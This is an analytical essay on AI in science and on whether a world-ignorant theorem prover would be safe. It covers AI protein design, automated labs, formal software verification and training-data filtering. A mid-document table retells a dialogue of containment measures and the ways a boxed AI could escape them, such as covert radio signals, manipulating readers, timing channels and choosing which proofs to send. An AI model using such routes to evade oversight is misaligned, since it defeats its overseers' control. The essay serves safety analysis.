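AlphaFold and AI-Newton each do one kind of task. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. One laboratory test aimed to make small proteins that stick to a chosen target, which is often the first step toward a drug. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional protein shapes for five targets. Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences for those shapes and picked the candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets.

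The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a rate of 19%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the difficulty depends heavily on the target. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of OpenAI's 35 successes were for one target and only one was for another. GPT-6.2 had more success at changing parts of antibody fragments that already worked, and 128 of 182 new versions bound. In a computer test of building proteins around a required piece, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, though GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion.

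This is impressive for a model that wasn't built for biology. According to oaoage, the models use mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology to reason about shapes, so broad reading can replace much specialised training, though it hasn't replaced all of it. OpenAI says the work doesn't demonstrate design from start to finish, because specialised tools did the screening. It also says its models are still weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, which is AlphaFold's speciality, and may have memorised some of the test material. Without a version of the experiment that leaves out the specialised models, nobody can tell how many of the 35 successes were due to GPT-6.2.

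GPT-6.2 also designed the shapes of the 287 proteins that failed, and the specialised models approved those proteins for testing. Nobody knew which proteins would fail until Onava made them.

### Data, choices and hands

When people say that an AI scientist would have to act in the world, they could mean that it needs data from experiments, that it needs to choose the experiments, or that it needs a body to do them with. A laboratory that OpenAI set up with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks shows the difference between choosing experiments and physically doing them. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how GPT-5 chose experiments to improve a mixture that makes proteins without living cells. People still handled the reagents and helped to improve the procedures.

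| | Source of experimental data | Who chose the experiments | Who did them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Structures measured since 1971 | Biologists | Biologists |
| AI-Newton | Simulations | The program, from a list of 46 | A simulator |
| GPT-6.2's proteins | Scientific text and specialised models | OpenAI chose the targets, and AI designed and screened the candidates | Onava |
| GPT-5's laboratory | Scientific text and its own results | GPT-5 | Automated equipment and people |

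It seems hard to learn science without experimental data. Even AI-Newton's simulations used laws that people had discovered by experiment. Observations and assumptions can sometimes substitute for experiments, as they did for Liu's network, but in practice the assumptions came from people who knew the experimental results.

For questions that other people have already investigated, a system can rely on their choice of experiments, as AlphaFold did. On a new question it has to choose its own, and choosing well can save a lot of work. Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds in a plant extract kills a bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing half of them together, then half of whichever half works, and so on, takes ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This halving rule is short and only determines which test to do next, which supports Ngo's claim that a system can have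 a little of the ability to plan experiments without having a lot of it. But halving works because someone has already listed the compounds and has a test that gives a clear answer. Thinking of the plant is more like what Yudkowsky had in mind, and no one knows a short rule for that.

A body seems the least necessary of the three, at least for the scientist itself, because another person or a machine can do the physical work of an experiment. The data GPT-5 got back from the laboratory was much closer to Ngo's collider file than to the sights and sounds of a body. OpenAI has since described a nearly autonomous AI chemist, built with GPT-5.4 and the company Molecule.one, that improved an important reaction for making drugs.

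An AI that is not physically present can miss problems that a person would notice. In the Ginkgo project, a mistake in converting units produced a plate that contained only two sugars, glucose and ribose, and so made no protein. A technician mixing it by hand might have noticed that nearly everything was missing. Instruments record only what someone decided to measure, while a person at the bench also sees that the liquid is the wrong colour or that mould is growing in the dish, which is how Alexander Fleming came across penicillin. Cameras and more sensors would reduce this problem, and a general-purpose model could interpret what they record. The model's input would then be closer to the video and sound at the other end of Ngo's scale.

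The GPT-5 laboratory is also some way from the cautious designs that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed. AI-Newton can only pick from a list, whereas GPT-5 writes its own experiments and is a general-purpose model that can also do tasks unrelated to science. OpenAI used GPT-5 because it already had the model, and the project doesn't show that science requires such a broad system. The project's main results all concern one protein and one kind of mixture, and a much narrower program might have searched through the recipes just as well.

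## Whether a mathematician ignorant of the world would be safe and useful

Nobody has shown that a system trained only on mathematics can match the models of 2026. If somebody built one that could, it would start out knowing nothing about people or computers. Whether it stayed that way would depend partly on what people asked it to do.

Yudkowsky explored this problem in a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, because she thinks it would be safer than one that acts. Bob replies that its builders would have to give it the goal of answering questions and nothing else, and that this goal is hard to define. He also wants the AI to be useful enough to protect people from the next dangerous AI, which somebody else may build without Alice's precautions. Alice adds restrictions, and Bob looks for a way around each one.

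| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| Seal the AI in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link | Currents in its circuits could alter the radio waves that leave the chamber |
| Run it inside three layers of simulation and tell it nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
| Don't tell it about people | It may work out a lot from its own code |
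| Limit each answer to a few bits | It can send extra information by choosing when to answer |
| Fix the time of each answer, and ask only which of two policies is better | It could choose the policy that helps a later, hostile AI |
| Let it only prove theorems chosen in advance, and show people only whether a checker accepted each proof | This might work, but now the AI is useless |

The last design, the provability oracle, is much safer because a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false theorem. The AI can still decline to prove a true one, so a rejection shows only that the checker received no valid proof. That gives the AI a little influence. If it could prove all of 20 theorems, it could choose which ones to prove and so send any of 2²⁰, or about a million, different messages. But to influence someone this way, it would have to know that somebody was reading the results and what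 that person would do next.

Alice's example is asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. The answer would have been useful, because mathematicians have proved many results that assume the hypothesis, but they would have learned nothing about why it's true. They are in a similar position with the real proof. In Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, says he is more confident in this proof than in any other he has seen, though nobody understands it. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that many mathematicians doubt such proofs are of much use. It also reports that the unpublished written version has about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge has admitted his figure of 250,000 was a joke.

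Mathematicians can at least study the real proof, which the oracle would not have given them, and people have already shortened it a great deal.

### Choosing the theorem

Bob complains that the oracle would be of little use in his field, AI safety, because people there hardly ever know which theorem they want. He thinks it could advance some areas of mathematics by decades, but AI safety by only a week or a month, because most of the work there is thinking up the theorems. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems too. Bob answers that it could then slip something harmful into the design of future AIs, so making it more useful this way would remove most of the safety.

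*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* tries to rebut the claim that a prover wouldn't help with AI safety at all. Its 20 suggestions include encryption that quantum computers can't break, better computer chips and a test of whether God answers prayers. But the list assumes an oracle that can also translate informal questions into formal statements, and commenters objected that this translation is the hard part. For example, one suggestion defines an AI as aligned if all living humans, simulated with unlimited time to study the results, would approve of what it had done. A formal version of that definition would need a description of every living human. The list's author estimated that only two or three of the suggestions would be practical with systems built before the singularity.

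Some of the suggestions also involve finding an object, such as a chip design, rather than proving a given statement. People would then manufacture the chip, which would give the AI far more influence than a yes-or-no answer does.

Bob's standard, preventing a catastrophe, is very demanding. By ordinary standards, faster mathematics is valuable even if it never prevents one. People took months to check Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's last theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude's formal version contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and a computer can check all of it.

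Verified software is a more practical benefit. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing formal proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because a checker rejects any invalid proof. If proofs become easy to produce, he would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go much further and want important machines to act only when there is a proof that the action is safe. A DNA synthesiser, for instance, would make only sequences proved safe. They want people, with help from AI, to keep control of the specification, the formal statement of what a system must do.

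Some properties are straightforward to define formally, such as that nobody can get into a computer without a valid password. It is much harder to define formally what makes DNA "safe for humans", because the definition would have to include a great deal of biology that nobody has worked out.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use for tasks such as reading compressed files. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes.

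Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of a program's possible inputs. A ten-byte input can take 256¹⁰ values, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and trying a billion a second would take 38 million years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the tested programs would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

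OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, and wrote fixes for them.

This is a good answer to the objection that a superhuman prover would be useless. It is weaker evidence that an *ignorant* one would be useful, because Claude is a general-purpose model and the project involved much more than proving given theorems. Before there was anything to prove, somebody or something had to supply the following.

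| What the proofs needed | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which functions to check, and what counts as failure | Existing fuzz tests |
| What each machine instruction does | A formal model of RISC-V, a family of processors |
| What happens when a program asks for memory or a file | A formal model of the Linux operating system |
| What the compression program zlib should do | RFC 1950, a published standard |
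| What the programming language Python should do | The behaviour of CPython, its main implementation |

Python is the clearest example of why proof wasn't enough. Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of the language and proved that it followed a formal description of Python. To check whether the description was right, the team ran 1.7 million random programs on the new interpreter and on CPython. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the remaining 850 or so cases were known oddities. That comparison was an experiment, like testing a theory of gravity against the motion of the planets, and skill at proving theorems could not have replaced it.

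The models also leave out programs that do several things at once, code loaded while a program runs, and faulty hardware, so the proofs don't cover them, according to OpenNET. Most real-world software doesn't run on RISC-V either. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86 processors, which are much more common but harder to model. Two companies produced it using leading AI models guided by human experts. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a memory error in the Lean software that the program runs on, which the proof didn't cover.

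### True theorems about the wrong thing

A specification can also be wrong in ways that a checker does not detect. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a specialised AI translator received a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator wrote a formal version in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number makes 3ˣ equal 5, so the false step became provable.

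Formal statements often compile without matching their intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus cite a system whose statements compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI's October release, or 13%, didn't state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

World knowledge doesn't always help an AI describe a real system formally. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a program that uses a method called Raft to keep data consistent across several computers. Claude returned more or less the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with how Etcd works. A system that had never read the paper couldn't have made that mistake, though it might not have produced anything useful.

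Some specifications require hardly any knowledge of the world. In Theorem Labs' earlier project, *lf-lean*, AI translated code from Rocq to Lean. A correct translation has to do the same thing as the original, so a program can generate the specification from the original code. A prover ignorant of the world would suit this kind of work well. But if the original does the wrong thing, a correct translation will too, and noticing the mistake requires knowing what the code is for.

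Anthropic's project also weakens the case for ignorance by showing that people can get verified software from a general-purpose model. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people can trust a checked proof whatever the intentions of the AI that wrote it, so they don't need to make the model ignorant first. Ignorance would protect them only from other things the model might do. It would also do little good if companies kept building general-purpose models, and Yudkowsky doubts that humanity could agree to build only provability oracles.

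### What mathematics reveals about the world

Contributors to a safety forum have argued about whether training an AI on pure mathematics would keep it ignorant of the world. One asked, roughly, whether anyone expected it to derive the physical world from the Peano axioms, the basic rules for whole numbers. The challenge is fair, because those axioms would be just as true in a universe without planets or people and so are no evidence about which kind of universe this is.

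Another contributor argued that an AI trained only on mathematics could still have goals beyond it. On this view, people who discovered that they were living in a simulation might well start to care about what was outside, and chess programs may lack such goals only because they aren't clever enough. The reply was that a network trained only on chess gains nothing by thinking about anything else. Using capacity for that would make it lose more games, so training should discourage it however large the network is. This reply seems right for a prover that starts from axioms, at least while its problems contain nothing about the prover or its surroundings.

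Even without the exercises about trains and ladders, textbooks contain names, dates and comparisons with familiar things, because people wrote them for other people. Lean's main library has some of this too, such as a definition called `RiemannHypothesis`, but developers could replace every name in the library with a number and the proofs would still work.

One contributor suggested doing the same to computer code, removing variable names and anything else that might give clues about the physical world. But the remaining numbers can also be clues. A calendar program adds a day to 97 years in every 400, which makes the average year 365 + 97/400 = 365.2425 days. A clever system could infer that something important to the programmers repeated every 365.2425 units. It would still need to learn much more to work out that they lived on a planet, and more still to know how to persuade them of anything.

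Another objection was that people can't reliably secure computers even against each other, let alone against a superhuman system running on one.

The need to communicate may be harder to avoid than any of these leaks. If people want to understand a proof, the system has to explain it in terms they know. People also have to tell the system what to prove. An ignorant prover could have produced the proofs for those 123 libraries only if somebody had given it the compiled code and detailed models of a processor and an operating system.

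### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers could also start with general text and remove what they don't want a model to learn. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and removed the relevant documents from the training data for some of them.

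Their filter looked for words such as "pathogen". The strict version discarded any document with at least two words on its list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and removed 5.0% of all documents in that stage. The model therefore classified as harmless nearly half of what the strict filter removed there. The milder filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

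The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed material, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted relearning the material when trained on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over as many as 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training often fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. Still, 300 million tokens is only roughly 0.055% of what the models originally trained on, so the result doesn't show that they would hold up against much longer retraining.

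The researchers could restore the knowledge much more easily by putting it in the prompt. Filtered models could use dangerous information they had never learned if, for example, a search tool supplied it. Extra safeguards helped, but no defence withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. This is a serious problem for an ignorant prover, because its users would have to put a lot of information in its prompts to get useful work out of it.

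Filtering out general knowledge of the world would also be much harder than filtering out biological weapons, which are a small topic with a distinctive vocabulary, because nearly every document mentions people or physical objects. Developers who wanted a model that knew nothing about the world would probably do better to choose a few kinds of text to keep. They also couldn't count on the model's other abilities surviving. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering didn't reduce unrelated abilities, but nobody knows whether mathematical ability is unrelated to knowledge of the world.

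### Axioms, code and science

A prover trained from axioms alone would be the most ignorant and the hardest to use. It couldn't read a paper or explain an idea in words, so people would have to write every question formally and work out what its proofs meant. It could still settle conjectures, and perhaps verify software if somebody wrote the specifications. It would then receive an exact description of a processor, but nothing in the description would show that processors, unlike symmetry groups, are physical objects. Being unable to tell the two apart in this way is probably the best protection that ignorance can offer, and it would weaken if the questions began to include facts about the system's own computer or the people using it.

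Training the prover on code as well would make it far more useful. It could fix bugs, translate programs and write some specifications itself. It would learn a lot about computers, but it might learn fairly little about people if developers removed names and comments from the code. Removing them would also remove information about what a program is for. In a banking program, the name `balance` suggests that a number probably shouldn't fall below zero. Without the name, the prover could still show that the number never does, but it would have no reason to propose checking. A person at the bank could propose the check instead. Relying on people in this way seems reasonable for software whose purpose they already understand, if it keeps the system from learning much about people.

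An AI for science would need to know much more about the world than one for mathematics. In the forum debate, one contributor asked how an AI could design a fusion rocket without considering whether the metal would crack once shaped into parts. People can't define a cure for cancer without mentioning patients who stay alive and well. Another contributor proposed having the AI optimise its designs for a hypothetical world rather than the real one. For a fusion reactor, that world could leave out politics and the people who might try to stop construction, so the AI could remain ignorant of them. But the hypothetical world would need accurate physics and materials, and one for testing cancer drugs would need human bodies. An AI that knew all this might still be safe, but mostly because it lacked goals, as Bengio hopes Scientist AI will, and only a little because of its ignorance.
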